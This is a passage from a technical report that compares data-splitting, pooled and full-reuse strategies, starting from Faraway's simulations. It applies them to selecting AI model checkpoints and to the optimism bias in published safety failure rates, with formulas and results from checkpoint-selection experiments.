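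Splitting also makes the parameter estimates less accurate. In large samples, estimating k parameters from n observations worsens the average log score by about k/(2n). A straight line with an unknown intercept, slope and noise level has three parameters, so with 48 observations the loss is about 0.03. Estimating from half of them doubles it to 0.06. Faraway gives a more cautious rate, at which the difference between split and full data shrinks like 1/√n. In both selection and estimation, a split analysis loses only what would be lost by starting with a smaller sample. Faraway therefore regards the loss as limited and predictable, unless the parts are too small to find or fit a model at all.

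The reuse cost of a split analysis is zero on average, because the estimation data had no influence on the selection and are therefore as good as a fresh sample. A full-data analysis uses the same observations to select a model and to estimate its parameters, and Faraway knows of no general way to predict how large the resulting reuse cost will be.

Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2017), in *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments*, show one way the loss from reusing data arises. They simulated 1,000 datasets with 50 observations and ten possible predictors, three of which mattered. They selected predictors with AIC, the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. AIC always kept the three real predictors but often added useless ones. When it did, the estimated noise was lower than the estimate from the true model, by about 6% on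 average. Intervals that should have contained the true mean response 95% of the time did so only about 86% of the time. By the formula above, understating the noise by 6% lowers the log score by less than 0.004, so intervals can be seriously overconfident even when the loss from reusing data is small.

Reuse and overfitting are separate problems. An analyst who always fits an overly complicated curve will predict badly, even without using the data to choose it. An analyst who carefully balances fit against complexity still has a reuse problem if they use the same data to choose the model and estimate its parameters.

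### Full data, split data, SAFE and VALID

Faraway compares four strategies. Apart from the full-data strategy, each begins by dividing the data at random into two parts.

| Strategy | Selects the model on | Estimates the parameters on | Estimates the prediction error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | All data | All data | All data |
| Split data | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 2 |
| SAFE | Part 1 | All data | All data |
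| VALID | Part 1 | Part 1 | Part 2 |

SAFE ("split analysis, full estimate") corresponds to a pooled report. For a given model, its estimation cost is as low as with full data, but it has the higher selection cost of a split. It also has some of the reuse cost, because part 1 is used for both selection and estimation. VALID keeps the predictions from part 1 unchanged and uses the errors on part 2 to recalculate their uncertainty.

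An example from *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) makes the risk in SAFE easy to calculate. An analyst has two observations of an unknown mean, each with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates the mean only if the first observation is above 3. The split-data estimate is the second observation alone, which is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 1. SAFE would average the two observations. If the true mean is 3, the SAFE estimate is 0.4 too high on average, but its mean squared error is only 0.5. If the true mean is 0, the estimate is 1.6 too high on average and its mean squared error is about 3. Pooling therefore reduces the error when selection was likely and increases it when selection was very unlikely.

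Like SAFE, data carving selects on one part and estimates from all the data, but unlike SAFE, it adjusts for part 1 having passed the selection. When the true mean is far above 3, the confidence interval from split data is about 41% longer than necessary, and carving avoids this. SAFE needs no special software, whereas Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, caution that the calculations for carving can be difficult and that software for it is not readily available.

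### The four simulations

For each combination of settings, Faraway simulated 4,000 datasets and scored the fitted models on 4,000 new observations from the true process. He used one third, one half or two thirds of the data to select a model.

| Simulation | Observations | Combinations | Better of full data and split data | Better of full data and SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-Cox transformation | 18 or 48 | 108 | Full data, always | Full data, often narrowly |
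| Stepwise variable selection | 60 | 48 | Full data, always | Often SAFE |
| Outlier deletion | 18 or 48 | 48 | Split data with heavy-tailed noise and 48 observations; full data with normal noise | Generally SAFE |
| Binary response | 18 or 48 | 72 | Split data with three or five predictors that matter; otherwise full data | Varies |

The Box-Cox method looks for a power of the outcome that has a straight-line relationship with the predictor. Faraway allowed the powers −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the logarithm. He varied the true power, the amount of noise and whether the predictor had any effect. With 48 observations, full data beat split data by only 0.03 to 0.05, close to the 0.03 expected from the estimation cost alone. With 18 observations, the gap reached about 0.3. SAFE beat split data in every combination, and VALID fell between them. The reuse cost was minimal, which makes sense with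 only five options.

In the second simulation, a stepwise procedure added or removed predictors one at a time as long as AIC improved. There were 5 or 15 predictors. Either all of them had an effect or none did, and they were either uncorrelated or very highly correlated. The loss from reusing data was now substantial, but full data still beat split data, mostly by a small margin. SAFE always beat split data. Selecting on two thirds of the observations was always the worst choice for split data, since it left 20 observations to estimate up to 15 weights and an intercept. VALID sometimes did badly, though it competed well with split data when two thirds of the observations were used for selection.

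Faraway then let the procedure consider second-order terms, such as squares and products of the predictors, although none belonged in the true model. Five predictors have 15 such terms. Splitting the data now tended to beat using all of it, particularly as the number of possible models grew. This result is the most direct support for his later argument about wide searches, but he gives no figures for it.

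The third simulation fits a straight line, deletes every observation whose residual is more than three times its estimated standard deviation, and repeats this until no such observation remains. Faraway calls the procedure crude and would not recommend it, but he considers it representative of how analysts discard inconvenient data. When the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, deleting them makes the outcome look more predictable than it is. The model never changes here, so there is no selection cost, and reuse accounts for most of the remaining cost. SAFE performed very well because it estimates the line from all the data, including the deleted points. This has little to do with splitting and is an argument against deleting the points.

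The last simulation predicted a yes-or-no outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. Stepwise AIC again selected among one, three or five predictors. With one predictor there was little to select, and full data did better. With three or five, split data did better when the predictors had real effects, and full data did better when they had none. Faraway left out VALID, which doesn't apply to a simple yes-or-no model because there is no separate error estimate to correct.

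The results with 18 observations were unstable. Score differences reached about 4, and Faraway treats a difference of 0.1 as meaningful. One likely reason is a shortage of the less common outcome. With five predictors that matter and no added noise, his formula produces "yes" about 91% of the time, so all nine observations in half the dataset are "yes" about 44% of the time. A model fitted to such a half will put the probability of "no" close to zero, and its log score will be very poor when a "no" occurs. Faraway found the results with 48 observations much more stable, so they are a better guide.

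### Does a wider search favor splitting?

Faraway concludes that splitting is better for prediction "except in specific circumstances", and that SAFE is the best way to do it. His simulations don't show that ordinary splitting is better. Full data did better in all 156 combinations in the first two simulations. Going by his descriptions of the other two, split data did better in at most about a sixth of all 276 combinations.

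Faraway acknowledges that the results are "not unfavourable" to full data but argues that simulations understate the value of splitting. A real analyst looks at graphs, notices odd points, tries a transformation and changes course, and nobody can program all of that. These judgements widen the search far beyond the models in a simulation, which raises the reuse cost. A wider search also makes selection harder, but he expects this to matter less because other models usually perform almost as well as the best one.

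The journal version argues for splitting more firmly than an earlier draft, although the simulations are almost the same. The draft's abstract only offered to discuss the choice between the two approaches, but in the published abstract Faraway argues for splitting "with some exceptions". He also added that SAFE is the best strategy. He softened one warning, changing "unlimited" losses from reuse to "large" losses. His summary for general readers, *Is data splitting good for you?*, is milder than either version. In it, he says that this kind of splitting can improve prediction, depending on the circumstances.

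Some of the simulation results fit his argument. Reusing the data did minimal harm with five transformations and substantial harm with many sets of predictors, and split analysis did better than full-data analysis once the search included second-order terms. The binary simulation fits less well, because full-data analysis did better there when none of the predictors mattered. Reuse might be expected to be especially harmful in that case, since everything the procedure finds is luck. But a split analysis also picks up useless predictors, and then has less data to show that their weights should be near zero.

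Theory also supports the argument. Rinaldo and colleagues prove that after an even split, the typical error in estimating the selected candidate's average shrinks like 1/√n, however many candidates there were. Without a split, the worst-case error is at least of order √(ln D/n), where D is the number of candidates. This bound grows slowly with D, as does the bias in the best checkpoint's score. Going from 5 predictors to 15 raises the number of possible subsets from 32 to 32,768, but √(ln D) by only 73%. The result for splitting holds for any selection procedure, including one that involves plotting the data and removing outliers.

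Even a very wide search need not be harmful if there is enough data. Leeb (2009), in *Conditional predictive inference post model selection*, studied linear regression with normally distributed data and a selection rule related to cross-validation. He proved that prediction intervals from the full data are approximately valid, and nearly as short as if the analyst had known the best candidate, except with a probability of at most

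C₁ × exp(ln(number of models) − C₂ × (n − size of the largest model)),

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. Doubling the number of models only doubles this bound, while each additional observation reduces it by a constant factor. Leeb's own example searches more than 10¹⁵ models with 2,000 observations. Faraway writes that no general theoretical results exist for finite samples, but Leeb's is fairly general, even if it doesn't cover an analyst's unrecorded judgements.

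The evidence most awkward for Faraway's argument comes from his own earlier paper, *Data Splitting Strategies for Reducing the Effect of Model Selection on Inference*. It compared the same four strategies under different names and judged them by whether their confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Faraway tried to imitate a real analyst with a program that carried out eight steps in order. It checked for outliers, influential points and uneven noise, considered transformations, selected variables in two ways, and finally reconsidered the points it had removed. He ran it 10,000 times in each of four situations, with 50 observations, five predictors and an even split.

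Full data did best when the data needed no special treatment, although all four strategies did reasonably well. With outliers, the equivalent of VALID did best. When the noise varied with the predictors, full data did worst, but none did well. When the true relationship was curved, full data and the equivalent of VALID did worst, and none did well. Faraway concluded that splitting made predictions less accurate without reliably making their stated uncertainty more accurate, and that it was "difficult to recommend". He also saw no reason to expect splitting to work better in more complex and realistic analyses, though he later argued the opposite.

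His later paper doesn't cite the earlier one or explain the change. The measure may account for part of it, since the log score combines accuracy and honesty in one number and the earlier paper looked at them separately. But the earlier paper predicted average responses instead of single new outcomes, which makes the effects of selection easier to see and should, if anything, have helped splitting. The simulations support SAFE over ordinary split data and show that the loss from reusing data can become large as the search widens. They don't establish that splitting beats full data in most real analyses. Splitting is easier to justify as a precaution, because the loss from a smaller sample is fairly predictable, while an analyst who has made dozens of informal choices can't tell how large the loss from reuse is. Neufeld and colleagues similarly point out that confidence intervals from split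 data remain valid after any informal exploration, whereas methods that correct a full-data analysis for selection need an exact description of the selection rule.

### When Faraway would split

Faraway recommends a split analysis when the analyst has no fixed idea of the model and plans to search for one using a range of numerical and graphical methods. He prefers full data in several other cases:

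- The models have so many parameters, relative to the number of observations, that splitting would endanger selection or estimation.
- The choice is simple and involves only a few possibilities, as it often does in a designed experiment.
- The analyst can specify the whole procedure in advance, and can therefore use the bootstrap or another resampling method to account for the selection.

Nested cross-validation can correct the selected model's score, but according to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), it doesn't prevent the analyst from choosing a poor model.

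Faraway calls his recommendations tentative and restricts them to independent observations with a continuous or yes-or-no outcome. He excludes grouped or time-ordered data, and studies that aim to explain a relationship rather than predict outcomes. Choosing among twenty saved checkpoints by a fixed rule is closer to his simple, specified choices than to an open-ended search, so his general preference for splitting doesn't automatically apply.

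Faraway recommends selecting on half of the data by default. This is a compromise, because the best fraction varied. One half worked well overall for the Box-Cox transformation. With split data, two thirds was the worst choice for variable selection and one third was the best for outlier deletion. Averages over 4,000 datasets also don't show how much one analysis can depend on a particular random split. *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (2025) warns that when nearly all outcomes are the same, different splits can lead to very different models. To compare methods, the researchers tried many splits until one selected the same model as the full data. An analyst who did that in practice would be using the supposedly fresh data to choose the split.

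Faraway also allows an analyst to move from a split to a full-data analysis, but not back. If the parts are too small to find and estimate a model, the analyst can combine them and accept the reuse cost. After selecting a model on all the data, however, the analyst has no fresh data left, and splitting the data then can't undo their influence on the selection. The analyst may combine the parts because there are too few data, but not because the result is disappointing. An analyst who returns to the full-data figure after a poor result on the second part is choosing the more flattering of two reports.

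## When a split beats full reuse for checkpoint choice

In Faraway's setting, the analyst selects a model and then has to estimate its parameters. A developer choosing among saved checkpoints has already finished training, so the evaluation prompts don't change any weights. The developer uses them to estimate only the chosen checkpoint's failure rate, and publishing that rate in effect predicts how often the checkpoint will fail on new prompts.

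Faraway's three costs apply to checkpoint choice with slightly different meanings. The selection cost is the harm from releasing a checkpoint less safe than the best one available. The estimation cost is the inaccuracy the published rate would have even if the developer had fixed the checkpoint in advance, because the number of prompts is finite. The reuse cost is the extra inaccuracy from scoring the chosen checkpoint on prompts that were used to choose it.

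Faraway combines all three losses in one log score, which works badly for checkpoints. With true failure rates of 4% and 6%, perfectly accurate reports would average 0.168 and 0.227. The safer checkpoint gets the better (lower) score, but only because its behavior is easier to predict. A checkpoint that fails on 99% of prompts would average 0.056, better than either. It is clearer to measure the loss from selection in percentage points of true failure rate and to use the log score only for the accuracy of the report.

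### From log score to squared error

Let q be the chosen checkpoint's true failure rate and p the published one. The excess log score is the average score of the published rate minus that of the true rate:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero at p = q, where its slope is also zero and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)). For small errors, therefore,

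excess log score ≈ (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)).

At a true rate of 5%, the approximation gives a log-score penalty of 0.00105 for an error of one percentage point in either direction. The exact penalty is 0.0012 for a published 4% and 0.0009 for a published 6%, so the approximation slightly underestimates the penalty for understating the rate. For a published 2%, the approximation gives 0.0095 and the exact value is 0.0163, so the approximation works only when the error is small compared with the rate.

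For a checkpoint fixed in advance, the squared error averages q(1 − q)/n, so the excess averages 1/(2n) whatever the failure rate. This agrees with a standard result that *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) uses as a benchmark. In large samples, n times the excess behaves like half of a chi-squared variable, which has an average of 1 when there are two possible outcomes.

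### Equally safe checkpoints

The comparison below is this report's own calculation. It assumes K equally safe checkpoints, the same correlation ρ between every pair, and enough failures for the normal approximation to hold.

Under full reuse, the error in the winner's published rate is √(q(1 − q)/n) times a sum of two terms. As before, these are the shared luck, √ρ × W, and the winner's separate luck, √(1 − ρ) times the lowest of K standard normal draws. The two are independent, so the mean squared error is M × q(1 − q)/n, where

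M = ρ + (1 − ρ) × (mean square of the largest of K standard normal draws).

The excess log score is therefore M/(2n).

In a split analysis, the developer chooses a checkpoint on a fraction f of the n prompts and reports its safety on the other (1 − f)n. The chosen checkpoint's luck on the selection set doesn't affect its score on the reporting set, so the excess is 1/(2(1 − f)n).

A pooled report is a weighted average of the results on the selection and reporting sets. The selection set has weight f and a mean squared error of M × q(1 − q)/(fn). The reporting set has weight 1 − f and a mean squared error of q(1 − q)/((1 − f)n). Multiplying each error by its squared weight and adding gives a pooled mean squared error of q(1 − q)(fM + 1 − f)/n. Dividing this by 2q(1 − q) gives an excess of (fM + 1 − f)/(2n).

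| Method | Estimation cost | Reuse cost | Total excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reuse | 1/(2n) | (M − 1)/(2n) | M/(2n) |
| Split analysis | 1/(2(1 − f)n) | 0 | 1/(2(1 − f)n) |
| Pooled report | 1/(2n) | f(M − 1)/(2n) | (fM + 1 − f)/(2n) |

The split eliminates the error from reuse but increases the estimation error. The pooled report reduces the reuse error to a fraction f of its full size without increasing the estimation error.

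Calculating M requires the mean square of the largest draw, which has no simple formula for general K. Teichroew published tables of it for up to 20 draws in 1956, according to *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025), which uses the same quantity to rate players. For larger K, one can add the squares of the largest draw's mean and standard deviation. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the mean as (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴ and gives a similar formula for the standard deviation. For K = 20, these formulas give a mean of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 0.525, so the mean square is 3.8.

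The next table gives the total excess in multiples of 1/(2n), which is the excess for a checkpoint fixed in advance. In these units, the total excess is M for full reuse and always 2.0 for an even split.

| Checkpoints (K) | Full reuse, ρ = 0 | Even pooled report, ρ = 0 | Full reuse, ρ = 0.8 | Even pooled report, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
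| 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

An even split gives a more accurate report than full reuse when M exceeds 2, and than the pooled report when M exceeds 3. If the checkpoints fail independently, these thresholds correspond to six and thirteen candidates. For other splits, the thresholds are 1/(1 − f) and (2 − f)/(1 − f).

With two checkpoints, choosing the better score does not make the report worse on this measure. The report is still biased, but the lower of two draws varies less than a single draw, which exactly offsets the bias. With three or more tied checkpoints, a pooled report beats full reuse unless ρ = 1.

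Whether a split helps depends as much on the correlation ρ as on the number of candidates. With twenty checkpoints, an even split beats full reuse only if ρ is below about 0.64, and beats the pooled report only if ρ is below about 0.28. At ρ = 0.8, the split beats full reuse only once there are nearly 80 checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run probably fail on many of the same prompts, so for a developer with twenty of them, splitting may well make the report less accurate.

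Faraway considers a log score difference of 0.1 meaningful, and all these differences are far smaller. With 1,000 prompts and twenty independent checkpoints, full reuse has an excess of 0.0019 and an even split has 0.0010. The differences look more important when measured as typical errors in the published rate. In the common-failure version, the root-mean-square error is 1.34 points for full reuse, 1.06 for an even pooled report and 0.97 for an even split. At ρ = 0.8, the figures are 0.86, 0.78 and 0.97.

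### The optimism left in a pooled report

A pooled report, which averages the results from the half of the prompts used to choose the checkpoint and the other half, can have a smaller squared error than a split and still understate the failure rate on average. The bias on the half used for choosing is √2 times that of full reuse, because the smaller sample is noisier. The other half adds no bias, so the average has √2/2, or about 71%, of the bias of full reuse.

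In the common-failure version with twenty checkpoints, pooling the selection prompts with fresh ones reduces the optimism from 1.29 points to 0.91 if the checkpoints are independent, and from 0.58 to 0.41 if ρ = 0.8. In general, pooling multiplies the optimism by √f, where f is the fraction of prompts used for selection. Halving the optimism therefore means choosing on a quarter of the prompts, and cutting it to a tenth means choosing on 1% of them, which is too few to choose well.

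### A theorem about splitting

The rule for M gives exact constants but relies on strong assumptions. Rinaldo and colleagues prove a theorem that needs much weaker assumptions, though it gives only rates. With D candidates, the worst-case error is at most of order 1/√n after an even split and at least of order √(ln D/n) without a split.

For independent checkpoints, M grows roughly like 2 ln K when K is large, so the typical error under full reuse grows like √(ln K/n). The theorem's lower bound is consistent with this growth and holds for every way of estimating the winner's average from the unsplit data. Subtracting an estimate of the optimism may therefore help in many cases, but it can't remove the extra factor in the worst case.

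Rinaldo and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the winner's error from the full data, even with few candidates and normal noise. This is because the bias depends on the true gaps between the candidates, and when those gaps are about as large as the noise, one can't tell from the data whether the candidates are tied.

They caution that the split and the full data may pick different candidates, so the two estimates may be of different quantities. This matters for safety because a split could give an accurate failure rate for a checkpoint that is much worse than the best one. They also prove that any method for estimating the best candidate's average, with or without a split, has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 2 ln D/n. In their example with 1,000 candidates, splitting estimated this average less accurately.

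### When the checkpoints differ

Choosing on fewer prompts does no harm if all the checkpoints are equally safe, so the calculation above ignores its effect on selection. Berman and colleagues give a formula for the expected loss when two options differ. Let Δ be the gap between the true rates and τ the standard deviation of the measured difference on the full set. On average, the chosen option falls short of the better one by Δ × Φ(−Δ/τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. An even split multiplies τ by √2.

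For the earlier pair with true failure rates of 4% and 6%, splitting the test set raises the chance of picking the worse checkpoint from 20% to 28%. This raises the released checkpoint's average true failure rate from 4.4% to about 4.55%. For any gap between two checkpoints, splitting raises that average by at most about 0.12τ. With 1,000 prompts and failure rates near 5%, that limit is 0.12 percentage points for independent checkpoints and 0.05 points at ρ = 0.8.

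With twenty checkpoints, the calculation depends on how much their true rates differ. The table shows the averages, assuming the true rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the checkpoint chosen on all 1,000 prompts | 4.45% | 4.20% |
| True rate of the checkpoint chosen on 500 prompts | 4.57% | 4.30% |
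| Optimism under full reuse | 1.04 points | 0.30 points |

In both cases, choosing on half the prompts makes the released checkpoint about 0.1 points less safe, or roughly 1,000 extra failures in a million prompts. But the split also keeps the report from overstating safety by 1.04 or 0.30 points. We can't decide which matters more by statistics alone, because the extra failures harm users and the overstatement misleads whoever relies on the report.

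Real differences between checkpoints also reduce the error that reuse adds. If λ is the fraction of the observed spread between checkpoints that comes from luck they don't have in common, then M − 1 is λ times its value for tied checkpoints. In this example, M falls from 3.8 to 2.8 for independent checkpoints, so an even split still gives the more accurate report. At ρ = 0.8, M falls from 1.6 to less than 1.2.

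Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations comparing two options with 20 to 100 observations, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Uncorrected reuse worked best when the options differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome. When the options were nearly tied, splitting and cross-fitting brought the bias close to zero. Cross-fitting chooses on one half of the data and measures on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This recovers some of the precision lost in a split, but if the halves choose different checkpoints, the average doesn't estimate the safety of either one. The methods' ranking by bias and squared error hardly changed for yes-or-no outcomes with base rates of 10%, 30% or 50%, which are well above the rates most developers would publish for a safety test.

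Other evidence suggests a selected checkpoint's lead is often partly real. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) tested classifiers that infer emotions from recordings of brain activity. When checkpoints were chosen using recordings from a new session, one type of network kept part of its gain on other recordings from that session in all three datasets. A simpler network did so less consistently. The paper warns that such gains don't justify reusing a final evaluation set for an independent performance claim.

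The small difference of 0.003 in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* is also easier to explain by real gaps between checkpoints, or strong correlation between their scores, than by tied checkpoints with independent scores. That study chose among eight checkpoints using 100 prompts. If the eight were tied and independent, with success rates near 50%, full reuse would inflate the chosen checkpoint's score by about 7 percentage points. If the same checkpoint wins on every one of many random halves, its average score on the unused halves must be nearly the same as its score on the full set. A checkpoint with a narrow lead due to luck would usually lose that lead on some of the halves.

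### When understating the danger is worse

Squared error penalizes reports of 4% and 6% equally when the true rate is 5%, but a regulator or customer may consider the 4% report worse. With twenty tied checkpoints at ρ = 0.8, full reuse has a smaller squared error than an even split, but it understates the true 5% by more than one point about 25% of the time. An even split does so about 15% of the time, and an even pooled report about 19%. If the checkpoints are independent, full reuse understates the rate by more than one point nearly 80% of the time.

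A developer can account for this concern by multiplying the squared error by a penalty whenever the report is too low. At ρ = 0.8, an even split beats full reuse once the penalty reaches about 2, but it beats the pooled report only once the penalty reaches about 7. In this example, a developer with a modest preference for caution would therefore reject full reuse, but only one with a strong preference would choose the split over pooling.

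A developer can also publish a corrected upper limit alongside the reused score, but the correction can be weakest when the developer chose the wrong checkpoint. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates, one of which was truly the best, and gave each a 90% interval with a Bonferroni correction. The winner's interval contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate won by luck. The correction's guarantee is an average over both situations, whereas an interval from a separate reporting set keeps its accuracy whichever candidate wins.

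### Rare failures

The rule for M doesn't work when a checkpoint might have no observed failures. In the rare-failure version with twenty independent checkpoints, full reuse reports zero about one time in eight, an even split about one time in twelve, and an even pooled report about one time in fifteen. Each method's average log score is therefore infinite, so we can't use M to rank them.

As checkpoints become more similar and ρ approaches 1, the chance of reporting zero failures under full reuse falls towards one in 150, the same as for a checkpoint fixed in advance, but with a split it stays at one in twelve. Splitting would make such reports much more frequent for a developer with very similar checkpoints and rare failures.

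Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that the observed frequencies are nearly as accurate as possible if every outcome is common enough. For a pass-or-fail test and 95% confidence, their condition requires about 118 expected failures, or a failure rate of nearly 12% on 1,000 prompts. This threshold is probably much higher than necessary. They also point out that the condition depends on the true failure rate, which the developer doesn't know, so the developer can't confirm that it holds for a reported rate.

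With rare failures, either method needs an interval or some smoothing. The simplest smoothing method, Laplace's, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe answer, so x failures on n prompts become a reported rate of (x + 1)/(n + 2). Zero failures on 500 prompts becomes 0.20%, and zero on 1,000 becomes 0.10%. A variant that adds half of each gives about half those rates. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) cites a bound on the expected excess log score of Laplace's method, which for two outcomes is ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)). That is about 0.001 for 1,000 prompts and 0.002 for 500, however rare the failures are. The bound applies to a checkpoint fixed in advance or measured on a separate reporting set, but not to one chosen under full reuse.

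Applying Laplace's method to the rare-failure example makes the averages finite. For twenty independent checkpoints, the excess log score is about 0.0014 under full reuse, 0.0009 with an even split and just under 0.0008 with an even pooled report. The split still beats full reuse, but the pooled report now beats the split, although the rule predicts the opposite at M = 3.8. The imaginary failure that the method adds raises every reported rate, which happens to offset part of the optimism left in the pooled report.

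An estimate based on a handful of failures is still imprecise after smoothing. Laplace's method amounts to assuming that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before testing, which few developers would believe about a safety-trained model. Its guarantee also holds on average over many samples. Mourtada shows that someone who wants a small error with high probability should let the amount of smoothing depend on the confidence required. For a published safety claim based on few or no failures, an upper limit on the failure rate is easier to interpret than a smoothed estimate.

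## Experiments with real checkpoints and prompts

The formulas so far depend on how strongly the checkpoints' scores are correlated in real training runs and how much the checkpoints truly differ. Chang and colleagues measured the resulting optimism directly, for accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions.

### One choice scored on two halves

Chang and colleagues did 75 fine-tuning runs, which produced 1,038 checkpoints. The runs covered 24 combinations of model, task and training method, each repeated with at least three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training examples. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues tested 45 of the runs on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions, 15 on 500 harder mathematics questions, and 15 on 4,000 commonsense questions.

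For each run, they split the test questions in half at random, found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored that checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process for 200 random splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. The difference is 1.29 points after rounding, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.59. It is a direct estimate of the optimism, since the other half had no influence on the choice.

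This bias comes from choosing a checkpoint on half of the questions. If the leading checkpoints are nearly tied, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so choosing and reporting on the full set would overstate accuracy by about 0.9 points. The best checkpoint was 0.97 points more accurate than the final one on the full set. Luck could therefore explain almost all of that lead, consistent with the tiny gain on unseen questions.

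The measured optimism of 1.29 points also gives a rough estimate of ρ. For equally accurate, independent checkpoints, the earlier formula predicts an average optimism over these 75 runs of 3.3 points if accuracies are near 50%, and 2.6 points if they are near 80%. Matching the measured value would require a ρ between about 0.76 and 0.85. Real differences between checkpoints also reduce the optimism, so the true correlation may be lower. But a developer can still use this effective value to predict the bias, and it is close to the 0.8 in the earlier examples.

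An error of 1.3 points hardly matters when accuracy is 70%, but this kind of error would matter more in a safety report. With the same number of checkpoints and prompts and the same ρ, a failure rate of 5% would have roughly half as much noise, so the optimism would be about 0.6 points. The published rate would understate the true failure rate by about an eighth.

### More selection data, but no clear gain over the last checkpoint

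Chang and colleagues compared three signals for choosing a checkpoint. The first is accuracy on validation questions, which are separate from the training and test questions. Each checkpoint generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, always choosing the most probable token. The second, checkpoint agreement, can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the run's checkpoints, then selects the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The third is the likelihood that a checkpoint assigns to a reference answer, measured by the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

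For 60 of the mathematics runs, they chose checkpoints using 32, 64, 128, 256 or all of the roughly 300 validation questions, and scored the chosen checkpoints on the separate test questions. They also trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with up to 1,024 validation questions. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Signal | Gain from about 300 questions instead of 32 | Gain over final checkpoint, mathematics | Gain over final checkpoint, commonsense | Optimism in the two-halves test |
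|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.59) |
| Agreement | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |
| Likelihood | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | no figure |

More validation data helped mostly by making the choice of checkpoint less harmful. With 32 questions, choosing by accuracy gave a checkpoint 0.31 points worse than the final one, although the interval for this difference just includes zero. With all the questions, the chosen checkpoint was about as good as the final one.

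The commonsense runs are the best evidence for this pattern, because Chang and colleagues fixed their plan before training and their choices before looking at the test scores. Going from 32 to 1,024 questions improved the checkpoint chosen by accuracy by 0.87 points and the one chosen by agreement by 0.27, but neither clearly beat the final checkpoint. The mathematics analysis reused completed runs, and its validation questions included reworded versions of the same problems. Keeping only one version of each problem reduced the gain from more data from 0.32 to 0.22 points. In a third test, with 1,024 distinct grade-school problems, the gain from more data was 0.40 points. The checkpoint chosen by accuracy beat the final one by 0.35 points, but the interval, −0.36 to 1.34, includes zero.

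These intervals are consistent with some benefit from choosing a checkpoint. In the main mathematics analysis, choosing by accuracy did better on average than the final checkpoint in 9 of 19 configurations and worse in 10. The average benefit there was probably no more than a third of a point, and scoring the chosen checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it inflated the result by several times that amount. If a developer reused its questions in this way, most of the improvement it reported over the final checkpoint would be due to chance.

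The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which is large enough that a developer can do badly by keeping the wrong one. However, the final checkpoint was usually close to the best.

Choosing by agreement also produced some optimism, even though it never used the correct answers. The most common answer is often correct, so a checkpoint whose answers happen to match the most common ones on a set of questions also tends to score well on that set. Hiding the correct answers from whoever makes the choice therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A developer that chooses a checkpoint by any property of its responses to the reporting prompts may have the same problem.

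### Why likelihood and behavior can diverge

Across the original 75 runs, choosing by likelihood gave checkpoints 0.76 points less accurate than the final ones, with an interval of −1.32 to −0.22. Saving checkpoints less often didn't change the direction of the result. The likelihood calculation covered only the first 512 tokens, but scoring complete answers led to the same choice in all 60 mathematics runs that Chang and colleagues checked. On the 1,024-problem test, however, the loss was only 0.10 points and the interval included zero.

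Too little data probably doesn't explain why choosing by likelihood did worse than keeping the final checkpoint. In the mathematics runs, the gap was 0.75 points with 32 questions and 0.70 points with about 300. If noise were the cause, roughly ten times as much data should have narrowed the gap more.

Chang and colleagues didn't investigate why likelihood and accuracy diverged, but their definitions show how this can happen. Likelihood gives equal weight to every token of the reference answer, including the wording, whereas accuracy depends only on the final result. Suppose a reference answer has 50 tokens, and the last is the correct number. An early checkpoint gives each of the first 49 tokens a probability of 80%, but gives the correct number 45% and a wrong number 50%. A later checkpoint gives the first 49 tokens 70% each and the correct number 90%. The early checkpoint has the lower,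 and therefore better, average negative log-likelihood (0.23 compared with 0.35), but it answers the question wrongly and the later one answers it correctly.

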